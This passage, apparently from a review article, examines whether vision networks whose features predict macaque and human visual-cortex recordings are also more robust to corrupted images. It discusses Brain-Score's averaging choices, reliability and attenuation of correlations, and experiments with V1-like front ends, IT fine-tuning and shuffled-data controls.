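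Predictions from other people's brains are used as the standard. They covered 96% of the most reliable direction and an average of 87% of the ten most reliable directions, weighted toward the more reliable ones.

The most informative comparison was between ImageNet-trained networks and copies with random weights. In 29 pairs, the trained network and its random copy predicted the brain almost equally well, with correlations that differed by at most 0.01. In 23 of these pairs, the recovery profiles differed by more than the researchers' threshold for normal differences between human brains, and the trained network had the better profile in 21 of those 23.

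A network with random weights can't recognise objects, so these ties between trained and random networks clearly show that models can predict neurons equally well but differ in ability. The ties come from early and intermediate areas, where simple features predict much of the response. They may be rarer in IT. The researchers do not identify what the missing directions represent, so we don't yet know whether they help models recognise objects in drawings or fog.

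### Features that the brain does not have

A regression can give a weight of zero to any feature that doesn't help predict the neurons. In the example with dogs and chairs, suppose the IT site responded to shape alone. The regression would then give the texture feature no weight, and the score would be just as high, even though network B's classifier depends heavily on texture.

Predicting in the opposite direction exposes such features. Sabine Muzellec and Kohitij Kar introduced reverse predictivity, a measure that uses the recorded neurons to predict each unit in the network. They found that this works much less well than using networks to predict neurons.

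In *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026) tried to narrow this gap by training a ResNet-50 without labels and adding a penalty that concentrated its activity in fewer dimensions. Recordings from 168 sites in macaque IT then explained 29% of the variance in the network's units, up from 12%.

After the improvement, the network predicted the neurons less well. Kostousov and colleagues combined the two directions in an index, 2FR / (F + R), where F is the share of neural variance that the network explains and R is the share of the network's variance that the neurons explain. The index rose from about 20% to 31%, while R rose from 12% to 29%. These rounded figures imply that F fell from at least 44% to about 33%, a larger loss than the "modest" one the paper describes.

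The rise in reverse predictivity also doesn't necessarily mean that the network became more like IT, because activity with fewer dimensions is easier to predict from almost anything. The starting value of 12% may be low partly because only 168 sites were recorded, and other IT neurons could carry some of the missing features. Still, network features that the brain lacks are a plausible source of failures on shifted images, and ordinary neural predictivity can't detect them.

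### Why researchers fit a regression anyway

Electrodes record from only a tiny fraction of the neurons in an area, and nothing in a network's training makes any one unit correspond to a particular neuron. Even comparing two monkeys requires a fitted mapping, because the electrodes in the second animal record from different cells. A test that required one-to-one matches could give two brains a low score even if they contained exactly the same information. Regression avoids this by testing only whether a weighted sum of the network's units can reproduce what the electrode recorded.

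*Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* recommends the strictest mapping that suits the question, because a strict mapping distinguishes between models better. Linear regression is reasonable for testing whether a layer contains the information in V4, but it is too permissive for testing whether the rest of the network uses that information as the brain does.

The paper also defends regression scores against the criticism that networks predict IT mainly through how they process backgrounds. IT neurons respond to backgrounds and to other things besides an object's category, so a complete model of IT should predict those responses too. This is a good reason to include them in a neural score, but part of the score may then have little to do with recognising objects.

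Failure on shifted images may not matter much to someone who wants a model of one brain area. V4 is an intermediate stage, and a network's middle layers could describe it well even if the later layers process that information poorly. On widely used IT recordings, the best networks already predict neurons about 90% as well as one animal's neurons predict another's. This is a success for the models, but it means their scores can differ only slightly, which limits how well those differences could predict robustness.

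Gusti Bagus and colleagues trained new classifiers and found a correlation between neural scores and accuracy on unusual images. Ren and Bashivan used the networks' own classifiers and found no significant correlation. The choice of readout may also be one reason their results differ.

A direct test would be to retrain the last layer of every network in a population on the same small set of varied images. Researchers could then compare how strongly neural scores correlate with accuracy on other shifted images before and after retraining. If the correlation rose clearly, the original classifiers had obscured a link between brain-like features and robustness. If it stayed near zero, the features that predict neurons were probably not the ones that help with shifted images.

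## How do the choice and averaging of benchmarks change the conclusion?

A correlation between Brain-Score and robustness may have little to do with neural predictivity, since Ahlert and colleagues found in 2024 that the overall Brain-Score mostly reflected behavioral benchmarks. Model rankings can also change with the choice of neural recordings or the way the same scores are averaged. Similarly, an average robustness score over many corruptions can hide gains on some and losses on others, and different formulas can produce different model rankings.

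### How well do the benchmarks agree?

Ahlert and colleagues compared alignment metrics in pairs across the 80 models that had a score on all of them, and found an average rank correlation of only 0.198. They give the number of metrics as 69 in the abstract and 50 in the introduction, and their charts show average correlations of 0.17 for 80 models and 0.21 for 42. These correlations are all low for measures that are supposed to show how brain-like or human-like a model is.

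Behavioral metrics agreed with one another much better, especially those using the images and answers Geirhos and colleagues published in 2021. V4 and IT metrics also agreed better within their own group than with other metrics. Neural and behavioral metrics correlated weakly, and sometimes negatively. One behavioral metric, based on which of three images people pick as the odd one out, agreed more with V1 scores than with other behavioral scores.

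Ahlert and colleagues conclude that alignment with human perception has several dimensions, if all the metrics are sound. At least one metric, a Brain-Score benchmark for Gestalt processing (how people group parts into wholes), may not be. Schrimpf and colleagues list a 2026 conference paper on this benchmark by Marin Dujmović and colleagues. According to its title, networks that do well on the benchmark do not support human-like Gestalt processing.

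### Why the overall score mostly reflects behavior

Brain-Score's overall score is the plain mean of a neural and a behavioral score. Ahlert and colleagues report that the behavioral score explained 95.25% of the variance in the overall score, while the neural score explained 33.33%.

The shares add up to 128.58% rather than 100% because models with higher behavioral scores also tended to have higher neural scores. Each share includes everything that one score can predict about the overall score, even what the other can also predict. Because the two scores together fully determine the overall score, the extra 28.58 points are the part that either score alone can predict. Once the behavioral score is known, the neural score explains only another 4.75%.

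If these shares are squared correlations, behavioral scores varied about 3.7 times as much as neural scores, and the two correlated at about 0.39. Both have the same weight in the mean, but behavioral scores would influence the ranking more because they vary more.

If robustness in such a population correlates at 0.50 with the behavioral score and not at all with the neural score, its correlation with the overall score is 0.44. If those two correlations are swapped, it is only 0.12. Some of the behavioral benchmarks also use noisy, stylised or sketched images, so part of a correlation of 0.44 could be circular.

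The two best models overall ranked only 71st and 75th on neural scores. Ahlert and colleagues tried two other ways of combining the metrics:

- They standardised each metric by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, then averaged the results. The new ranking correlated at 0.92 with the original. Behavior still dominated, because a few models had extremely unusual neural scores.
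- They ranked the models on each metric and averaged the ranks. The new ranking correlated at only 0.47 with the original.

Neither standardised scores nor ranks are clearly the right choice. A model's standardised score changes whenever someone adds other models to the platform. Ranks discard the size of the differences, so a negligible gap between two models can count as much as a large one. The researchers did not consider the changes in model order dramatic, but they warned that correlations between brain-likeness and other quantities could change quite a lot.

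### Other recordings from the same brain area

The choice of recordings matters even within IT. Kubilius and colleagues tested whether models that predicted their original IT data well also predicted recordings from new monkeys. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.87 when the new monkeys had seen the same images, but at only 0.57 when they had seen 1,600 photographs of a very different kind. Both comparisons used new monkeys, so the images probably account for much of the difference.

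How much could this change a conclusion about robustness? Let a be the correlation between two alignment scores, and b the correlation between one of them and robustness. The other score's correlation with robustness must lie within these limits:

a × b ± √((1 − a²) × (1 − b²))

The table assumes b = 0.40. The third column gives a × b, the correlation expected if the second score relates to robustness only through what it shares with the first.

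| Pair of alignment scores | Correlation between them | Expected correlation of the second with robustness | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-Score with and without standardising | 0.92 | 0.37 | 0.01 to 0.73 |
| IT, new monkeys, same images | 0.87 | 0.35 | −0.10 to 0.80 |
| IT, new monkeys, different images | 0.57 | 0.23 | −0.53 to 0.98 |
| Brain-Score by mean score and by mean rank | 0.47 | 0.19 | −0.62 to 1.00 |
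| Average pair of metrics | 0.20 | 0.08 | −0.82 to 0.98 |

The ends of these ranges are unlikely in practice. Still, two careful studies of the same 50 models could use different IT recordings and find correlations of 0.40 and 0.23, and only the first would be statistically significant.

### Has Brain-Score changed since 2024?

The platform now has far more benchmarks, but as of September 2025 it still averaged them the same way. Ahlert and colleagues counted 51 metrics, while *Test, Build, Apply* (2025), a talk abstract from the European neuroscience infrastructure EBRAINS, reports over 100 neural and behavioral benchmarks. The shares of 95.25% and 33.33% may therefore be out of date.

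*Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (De Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues, 2026) lists the Brain-Score results of 12 well-known networks as of 8 September 2025. The overall score was still the mean of the neural and behavioral scores, and the neural score was the mean of the scores for V1, V2, V4 and IT. ResNet-50, for example, scored 0.326 on neural data and 0.397 on behavior, so its overall score was 0.362.

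Each area counts for a quarter of the neural score, however many benchmarks it has. The exported table has 32 columns of benchmarks and subgroups under V1 but two under V2, so a single V2 benchmark has far more influence than most V1 benchmarks. Hoak and colleagues describe their neural average as a mean over all the neural benchmarks, which would give more weight to areas with more benchmarks. Two studies could therefore both report an "average neural score" from Brain-Score but calculate it differently.

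Missing results are another problem. In the 2025 export, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 have neural scores of 0.081 and 0.044, far below ResNet-50, although the three networks differ mainly in depth. Some benchmarks were probably never run on the two deeper networks and count as zero. Ahlert and colleagues had already found that most models fell into groups with 50, 33, 30 or 5 non-zero scores, presumably because developers did not rescore their models when the platform added benchmarks.

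Two such networks are enough to reverse a correlation in a small population, as a calculation from the 12 published scores shows.

| | All 12 networks | Without ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between neural and behavioral scores | −0.14 | 0.66 |
| Variance in overall score explained by behavior | 61% | 96% |
| Variance in overall score explained by neural score | 26% | 63% |

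De Paolis and colleagues used all 12 networks to test whether more brain-like networks group texture images more like people do. They found no significant correlation with any Brain-Score value. But with 12 networks, a correlation has to exceed 0.58 to be significant, and the two suspect neural scores could have hidden a relation or created one. Robustness studies that take scores from the public table should first remove models with incomplete results.

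### How unreliable differences weaken a correlation

Even complete scores may not distinguish the models well. The reliability of a score is the share of its variance across models that comes from real differences between them, and the rest is measurement error. Charles Spearman showed in 1904 how such error weakens a correlation:

measured r = true r × √(reliability of one score × reliability of the other)

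Suppose that neural predictivity and robustness truly correlate at 0.50, and that their reliabilities are 0.30 and 0.90. If the errors in the two scores are unrelated, the measured correlation is 0.50 × √(0.30 × 0.90) = 0.26. To have an 80% chance of a significant result, a study would need about 114 models at a measured correlation of 0.26, compared with about 29 at 0.50.

A reliability of about 0.30 is possible even for good recordings. The correlation of 0.87 that Kubilius and colleagues found between two groups of monkeys can serve as a rough estimate of the reliability of IT scores in their population. It would mean that 87% of the variance was real and 13% was error. In a narrower population, where real scores vary only a quarter as much, the real variance is 16 times smaller and the error stays the same:

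(0.87 / 16) / (0.87 / 16 + 0.13) = 0.29

Brain scores may vary little among similar, fully trained networks. *System identification of neural systems* (2023) compared markedly different architectures on Brain-Score's public recordings and found minimal differences after training on ImageNet, with a spread of 0.021 for V2, 0.023 for V4 and 0.016 for IT. V1 was the exception, because networks with a V1 front end scored significantly higher than the rest. The type of score also matters. In *Only Brains Align with Brains*, the best regression scores reached the level of agreement between people, but RSA scores showed no similar limit.

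Robustness scores usually have much less measurement error than neural predictivity scores. An accuracy of 76% on 50,000 images has a standard error of 0.2 percentage points. The error is larger for claims about an architecture than for claims about a particular trained network, because training the same architecture twice can produce networks that differ in robustness.

The noise ceiling depends only on the recordings, while reliability also depends on how much the compared models differ. The sample output from Brain-Score lists a ceiling of 0.816 and an error of about 0.0055 in the model's score. If many models had this error and their measured scores had a standard deviation of 0.02, the reliability would be 0.92. If the standard deviation were 0.0066, the reliability would be about 0.3, although the ceiling would still be 0.816. Dividing all scores by the ceiling would not change the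 reliability, because it would enlarge the differences between models and the errors equally.

Low reliability could also explain some of the disagreement between benchmarks. If every metric had a reliability of 0.30, the average correlation of 0.198 would correspond to a true correlation of 0.66. Alignment would then have fewer separate dimensions than one would infer from the raw correlations.

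Researchers can estimate reliability by splitting the recording sites into two halves, scoring every model on each half, and correlating the two sets of scores across models. They can then divide the measured correlation by the square root in Spearman's formula. The corrected correlation is sensitive to the reliability estimate. In the example above, it would be 0.61 if the neural score had a reliability of 0.20, and 0.43 if the reliability were 0.40.

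A highly reliable ranking may not hold for other images. Shen and colleagues report correlations of 0.970 to 0.999 between different people's patterns of alignment with vision models, but all these people had viewed photographs from the same collection. The correlation of 0.57 for IT suggests that a ranking can be much less stable when the images change.

### What an average over corruptions can hide

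ImageNet-C contains three kinds of noise, four of blur, four of weather and four of digital change. If a neural score correlated at 0.5 with accuracy on noisy images and at −0.5 with accuracy on images with simulated weather, and both accuracies varied equally across models, the score's correlation with their average would be zero. A study that reported only the average would miss both relations. Such trade-offs are realistic, since changes to the V1 front end can help with some corruptions and hurt with others.

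In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*, an early version of their ImageNet-C paper, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2018) added a step that removes noise from images before ResNet-50 classifies them. The network's mean corruption error rose from 76.7 to 82.1. They suggest that the step also slightly blurred images without noise, which outweighed the gain on noisy ones. Only three of the 15 corruptions are types of noise, so a method that helps with noise alone can easily look harmful on average.

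Their results also include two networks with the same clean error rate, 24.6%, and almost the same mean corruption error, 73.3 for a Multigrid network and 73.6 for an MSDNet. The Multigrid network was noticeably better on noisy images, so the MSDNet must have been better on some other types of corruption. A neural score that predicted resistance to noise should be higher for the Multigrid network, even though the two averages are almost the same.

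A single corruption can also have a large effect on the mean. SqueezeNet, a small network, made slightly fewer errors than AlexNet on clean images but had a higher mean corruption error, 104.4 compared with 100. About half of the excess came from JPEG compression, on which SqueezeNet made 34% more errors than AlexNet. It made 3% fewer errors than AlexNet on fog and brightness changes.

### Three measures, three winners

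The formula for robustness can change how networks rank, even on the same images. In this invented example, three networks classify clean, noisy and foggy images. AlexNet, the reference for corruption error, misclassifies 90% of the noisy images and 50% of the foggy ones.

| | Network P | Network Q | Network R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy (%) | 80 | 78 | 60 |
| Accuracy with noise (%) | 44 | 26 | 38 |
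| Accuracy with fog (%) | 60 | 74 | 54 |
| Mean accuracy on corrupted images (%) | **52** | 50 | 46 |
| Share of clean accuracy lost (%) | 35.0 | 35.9 | **23.3** |
| Mean corruption error (lower is better) | 71.1 | **67.1** | 80.4 |

Network P is right most often on corrupted images. Network R loses the smallest share of its clean accuracy. Network Q has the lowest corruption error, because dividing by AlexNet's errors gives more weight to mistakes on fog, where AlexNet made fewer. Network Q's corruption error is (74/90 + 26/50) / 2 = 0.671, or 67.1%.

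If network R also had the highest neural score, a study could report that the most brain-like network was the most robust or the least robust, depending on the measure. Absolute accuracy is usually the most useful of the three measures for someone choosing a network. The share of accuracy lost reduces the influence of clean accuracy but can make weak networks look robust, since a network that guessed at random would lose nothing.

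This choice particularly affects results for adversarially trained networks, because their training lowers clean accuracy. In the 2020 study of the V1 front end, adversarially trained ResNet-50 recognised clearly fewer corrupted images than the standard version, but the two kept almost the same share of their clean accuracy (51.8% and 51.3%). Adversarial training also tends to raise neural scores, so in a population with many such networks, neural scores could correlate negatively with absolute accuracy but show no correlation with the share of accuracy retained.

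These choices also increase the number of possible results. Six alignment scores (V1, V2, V4, IT, behavior and the overall score), four groups of corruptions and three measures of robustness give 72 correlations. If none of the relations were real, three or four would be significant by chance at the usual threshold. Researchers can guard against this by choosing the main comparison before seeing the results, and by publishing the scores for each brain area and corruption so that others can try different averages.

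## Why can adding brain-like structure help when the population correlation is weak?

Researchers can detect a gain of one or two percentage points when they add brain-like structure to a single network and keep everything else the same. The models in a population also differ in size, training images and training method, which can change accuracy on corrupted images by ten points or more, so a small benefit from brain-like structure would hardly affect the correlation. The benefit may also have little to do with the brain, since some networks become just as robust when researchers replace the neural data with simple comparisons of pixels.

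### Fine-tuning towards IT recordings

Dapello, Kar and colleagues trained CORnet-S further so that it would keep classifying objects correctly while the activity in its IT layer became more similar to recordings from three macaques. They measured this similarity with CKA, which has no fitted weights, so training could raise it only by changing the network's features.

The researchers varied the training conditions to produce networks with a range of IT similarities, which they checked on three other macaques. Networks with higher IT similarity made mistakes more like people's and resisted PGD attacks better. The gains carried over to images with different statistics, but not to kinds of objects missing from the IT training data.

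Differences in size or ImageNet training can't explain this correlation as they might in an ordinary population, but the strength of the extra training could still be a common cause. A network trained on any demanding second goal may develop smoother features, and only a comparison with networks trained on meaningless targets can rule this out. The robustness tests used adversarial attacks, so they don't show how IT training affects performance on foggy images or drawings.

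The benefit may depend on the network's initial robustness. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2022) suggests that adversarially trained networks may already resist attacks as well as neurons do. If so, training a standard network to match IT more closely could help, while doing the same to an adversarially trained one could add little. A correlation across both kinds of network would mix the two cases.

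### Copying the measured mix of V1 cells

The V1 front end from 2020 has been easier to test on corrupted images. In *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness*, Barbulescu, Marques and Oliveira (2023) asked whether any bank of V1-like filters would help, or only one with the mix of cell properties found in real V1. They attached two versions of the front end to ResNet-18, each with 512 filters and no internal noise.

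In the biological version, the filters' preferred stripe widths and sizes followed distributions measured in primate V1, including how the two vary together. In the uniform version, the researchers drew each property evenly and independently from the same range. They trained four copies of each network on Tiny ImageNet (100,000 small images in 200 categories) and tested them on the 15 standard corruptions. The averages below are calculated from their published accuracies.

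| Network | Clean (%) | Noise (%) | Blur (%) | Weather (%) | Digital (%) | All 15 corruptions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-18 | 57.7 | 21.1 | 17.2 | 24.1 | 25.9 | 22.1 |
| Uniform V1 front end | 55.7 | 22.0 | 16.6 | 23.7 | 25.1 | 21.8 |
| Biological V1 front end | 56.6 | 24.2 | 17.7 | 26.4 | 27.4 | 23.9 |

The biological version did better than the uniform one on every corruption. Barbulescu and colleagues report an average relative gain of 8.72%, or about two percentage points. The gain over the standard network was 7.85%, or less than two points, though the biological version did slightly worse on reduced contrast and pixelation. The uniform version did no better than the standard network on average, so V1-like filters were not enough by themselves.

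The researchers traced the difference to which filters most influence the rest of the network. They measured the influence of each filter type by multiplying the number of filters by their average response and by the weight the next layer gave them. The next layer treated similar filters similarly in both versions (r = 0.75), but the most influential filters were different. The researchers attributed the uniform version's weakness mainly to filters for very fine stripes in a tiny patch of the image, and real V1 has few cells like these.

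Barbulescu and colleagues argue that the biological version does more than blur the image, because both versions have similar numbers of filters for fine stripes and the biological one performs slightly better on clean images.

However, the word "necessary" in the paper's title is too strong. The experiment compares the biological mix with only one alternative, and an invented mix that also left out the tiny fine-stripe filters might work just as well. The researchers also did not test how well either network predicts V1 recordings.

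### Gains on some corruptions, losses on others

A closer match to V1 does not always help, even with the same front end. Baidya, Dapello and colleagues (2021) trained eight versions on Tiny ImageNet, removing or changing one part at a time, in *Combining Different V1 Brain Model Variants to Improve Robustness to Image Corruptions*. The table shows five of them and a combination of all eight, again with averages calculated from the published accuracies.

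| Network | Clean (%) | Noise (%) | Blur (%) | Weather (%) | Digital (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-18 | 58.9 | 21.6 | 17.9 | 25.5 | 27.2 |
| Full V1 front end | 52.3 | 29.3 | 19.5 | 24.0 | 26.6 |
| Without internal noise | 56.0 | 24.2 | 18.2 | 26.7 | 27.5 |
| Coarse stripes only | 39.0 | 31.3 | 33.5 | 19.0 | 26.6 |
| Medium stripes only | 49.3 | 31.4 | 31.4 | 25.7 | 32.0 |
| Fine stripes only | 54.6 | 26.2 | 16.6 | 23.7 | 25.5 |
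| Outputs of all eight versions averaged | 59.3 | 34.6 | 27.0 | 30.0 | 33.3 |

The version with only coarse stripes recognised almost twice as many blurred images as the standard network but did much worse on weather effects. All eight versions did worse than the standard network on clean images, fog and reduced contrast.

Baidya and colleagues report that no version beat the standard network in all four categories. But in simple averages of their accuracies, three versions beat it in all four: the one with medium stripes, the one without internal noise and another with weaker internal noise. The researchers divided each accuracy by the standard network's, which gives more weight to corruptions on which the standard network is less accurate, such as reduced contrast. This may explain part of the discrepancy.

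The medium-stripe version counts against the idea that copying V1 more faithfully makes a network more robust. Both it and the full front end differ from a standard network in a brain-like way, but the medium-stripe version leaves out the coarsest and finest stripes that V1 cells respond to. It still averaged 30.0% accuracy over the 15 corruptions, compared with 24.5% for the full front end.

The version without internal noise has the same design as Barbulescu and colleagues' biological version. Its average gain over ResNet-18 was 1.0 points here and 1.7 in the later study. The standard ResNet-18 averaged 23.2% here and 22.1% there, although the architecture and test set were nominally the same. A one-point gain therefore means little unless each network is trained several times.

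Combining the eight versions raised the average to 31.0% without reducing clean accuracy. Averaging the outputs of several networks usually helps, so Baidya and colleagues also combined eight copies of the standard network, which reached 25.3%, and eight copies of the full front end, which reached 27.9%. The three-point gain over the copies of the full front end came from the variety among the front ends. The researchers call this way of combining the front ends hardly biologically plausible.

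### A closer match to V1 with almost no gain

*Explaining V1 Properties with a Biologically Constrained Deep Learning Architecture* modifies ResNet-50 with several components modelled on the visual system, and reports both V1 scores and corruption results for the modified networks. One component is cortical magnification, which processes the centre of the image in more detail than the edges, as V1 does. Another is tuned normalisation, which divides each unit's response by the activity of units that receive input from the same part of the image but are tuned to other features.

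| Version of ResNet-50 | ImageNet accuracy (%) | V1 predictivity | Match to V1 cell properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 61.3 | 0.295 | 0.805 |
| Tuned normalisation | 60.8 | 0.274 | 0.820 |
| Cortical magnification | 54.8 | 0.370 | 0.805 |
| Four components together | 55.1 | 0.357 | 0.852 |

Tuned normalisation was the only component that improved overall accuracy on corrupted images, by half a percentage point, but it lowered V1 predictivity. Cortical magnification raised V1 predictivity far more than any other single component but did not improve robustness. It also reduced ImageNet accuracy by 6.5 percentage points, which may have cancelled a benefit on corrupted images.

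The training procedure could also explain the difference from Barbulescu and colleagues' result. They trained the rest of the network on Tiny ImageNet with the V1 front end already in place, so the later layers could adapt to it. In the 2023 networks, only the final classifier could adapt.

### Replacing the brain with pixels

If a constraint derived from the brain makes a network more robust, the useful part of it may not be specific to the brain. Attias, Pehlevan and Obeid (2024), in *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data*, tested this for a method that Zhe Li and colleagues had published in 2019. Li's team trained a network to classify small greyscale photographs while also treating pairs of images as similar or different in the way mouse V1 does:

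total error = classification error + α × mismatch in image similarities

The weight α sets how much the similarities count. Because neural recordings are noisy, Li's team took the target similarities from a model fitted to the recordings. Attias and colleagues found that these targets had a correlation of 0.83 with the pixel similarities of the images.

They then used pixel similarity as the target. This made the network somewhat more robust to random noise and to one type of adversarial attack, but not to attacks that had been designed on another network. The results improved when they simplified the target further. With the threshold they used most often, the rule was:

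- If two images had a pixel similarity above 0.8, the network should treat them as the same.
- If the similarity was below −0.8, it should treat them as opposites.
- In all other cases, it should treat them as unrelated.

Two photographs with a similarity of 0.9 would get a target of 1, and two with a similarity of 0.3 a target of 0. Networks trained this way used no neural data but were about as robust as those trained on the mouse V1 targets. They also did better than an ordinary network on all 15 corruptions in a greyscale version of CIFAR-10-C.

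Both methods failed against another attack, SimBA, which suggests that they protect the network in a similar way. The pixel-trained networks relied more on coarse image structure, and most of the effect was in the earliest layer. A network that treats nearly identical images as the same will react less to small changes.

The mouse data may have helped because V1 roughly preserves pixel similarity, which anyone can calculate from the images alone. A gain from brain data therefore does not show that the network needed to become more brain-like. Pixel similarity is a less likely explanation for gains from higher areas such as IT, where two very different views of an object can produce similar activity.

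### Shuffled recordings as a control

Another control shuffles the recordings across images, so that the response to a picture of a dog might be paired with a picture of a car. The responses keep their overall distribution but no longer carry information about the images they are paired with. If shuffled recordings help as much as real ones, the benefit comes from the extra training goal itself.

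*Monkey upload* (Jain, Sumbetla and Cottrell, 2026) describes earlier studies, including one in which Federer and colleagues (2020) trained a network with macaque V1 recordings. The training improved the network's accuracy and its tolerance of wrong training labels, but shuffled recordings, or random numbers with similar statistics, also improved both.

Jain and colleagues extended the test to V1, V4 and IT together. They trained CORnet-Z, a small relative of CORnet-S, to recognise 100 kinds of object while matching macaque recordings from all three areas. They tested it on 19 corruptions and repeated the training ten times with different starting weights. They also compared three formulas for the match between network and brain:

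- DCCA rewards correlation between the two after a learned transformation of each.
- VICReg brings the two responses to an image together while keeping the features varied.
- InfoNCE also separates the network's response to one image from the brain's responses to others.

| Formula | Significant gains over training without recordings | Real recordings compared with shuffled ones |
|---|---|---|
| VICReg | Contrast, saturation, fog and frost | Significantly better on 9 of 19 corruptions, including contrast, fog and frost |
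| InfoNCE | Contrast (the abstract counts two corruptions) | No difference |
| DCCA | None | Much better on all 19 corruptions |

The DCCA result shows why real recordings need to be compared with both shuffled recordings and an ordinary network. Real recordings did much better than shuffled ones, but only because the shuffled ones made the network worse. With InfoNCE, real recordings improved accuracy on low-contrast images, but shuffled recordings worked equally well. Only VICReg with real recordings beat both the shuffled control and the ordinary network, for contrast, fog and frost. The V1 front ends of Baidya and colleagues had done worse than a standard network on contrast and fog.

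Jain and colleagues used all the recordings for training, so they could not check whether the networks predicted new neural responses better. Training on the recordings may have produced the gains without raising neural predictivity. CORnet-Z also classified only about 45% of clean images correctly, and the result may not hold for stronger networks.

When the researchers used DCCA to train with one brain area at a time, only IT helped, and only on pixelated and JPEG-compressed images. They suggest several reasons why Dapello, Kar and colleagues found a clearer benefit from IT, including a deeper network with ImageNet training and recordings limited to ten object categories. Those studies also measured different kinds of robustness.

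### A correlation of 0.98 without the expected cause

Controls have given clearer results for adversarial attacks. In *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) trained networks to match functional MRI scans from seven areas of the human visual pathway. Matching higher areas improved adversarial robustness more than matching early ones. The networks also did better than controls trained with random signals or with shuffled scans from V1 and TO, a high-level area.

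The information in the scans therefore seems to matter, at least for adversarial attacks. It may be fairly coarse, since Shao and colleagues report that the broad structure of similarities between images is enough to reproduce the main pattern of gains. High-level brain areas group images partly by category, so labels or another network might also provide some of this structure.

The researchers then looked for the cause of the gains. People recognise objects mainly from a middle range of detail, between 28 and 56 stripes across the image in this study. Across ten networks, the gain in robustness correlated almost perfectly with a shift towards this range (ρ = 0.98) and strongly with a shift towards much coarser detail (ρ = 0.87).

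To test whether these shifts caused the robustness, Shao and colleagues trained new networks without brain scans. They altered 30% or 50% of the training images so that only the chosen range of detail kept its structure. The networks came to rely more on that range, but those trained towards the middle range became less robust, and the stronger version of the training made them worse still. Training towards coarse detail improved robustness slightly, although it produced a much larger shift than training on brain scans had. Training towards both ranges reduced robustness.

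A network trained on altered photographs may learn to use the right range of detail in the wrong way. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that the brain's preferences may come from how its cells are built, which changing the training images does not reproduce. Even so, the correlation of 0.98 would have been a poor guide to building a robust network.

### How a real effect can disappear in a population

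A weak correlation can be equally misleading. Suppose that, in otherwise identical networks, raising the neural score by 0.05 improves accuracy on corrupted images by 2 percentage points. If neural scores in a population have a standard deviation of 0.02, this effect contributes a standard deviation of only 0.8 points to accuracy. Suppose that all other differences between the models contribute 8 points and are unrelated to the neural score. The correlation is then:

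r = 0.8 / √(0.8² + 8²) = 0.10

A study comparing models would need about 790 independent models for an 80% chance of finding a correlation this weak significant. An experiment on one network could detect the same effect with eight training runs, four with the added structure and four without. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.5 points between runs, the difference between the two group averages has a standard error of 0.35 points, and a gain of 2 points is more than five times that.

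The 2020 study of the V1 front end suggests that such proportions are realistic. The front end improved ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C by 1.2 points, but training on adversarial noise and stylised images improved it by 13.8 points. In a population that includes both kinds of network, differences in robustness will mostly reflect the training images.

The correlation can even have the wrong sign. Networks trained on huge internet collections are often more robust but predict V4 less well. If the other influences on robustness correlate at −0.2 with the neural score, the same beneficial effect gives:

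r = (0.8 − 0.2 × 8) / √(0.8² + 8² − 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 8) = −0.10

Adjusting for training data and clean accuracy would help, but only if researchers have measured every important difference between the models.

Brain-based training may also improve robustness without changing the neural score, since removing the front end's internal noise changed robustness but hardly affected the V1 score. Barbulescu, Baidya and Jain did not report neural scores for their modified networks, so the networks' gains can't be compared directly with a correlation between neural predictivity and robustness.
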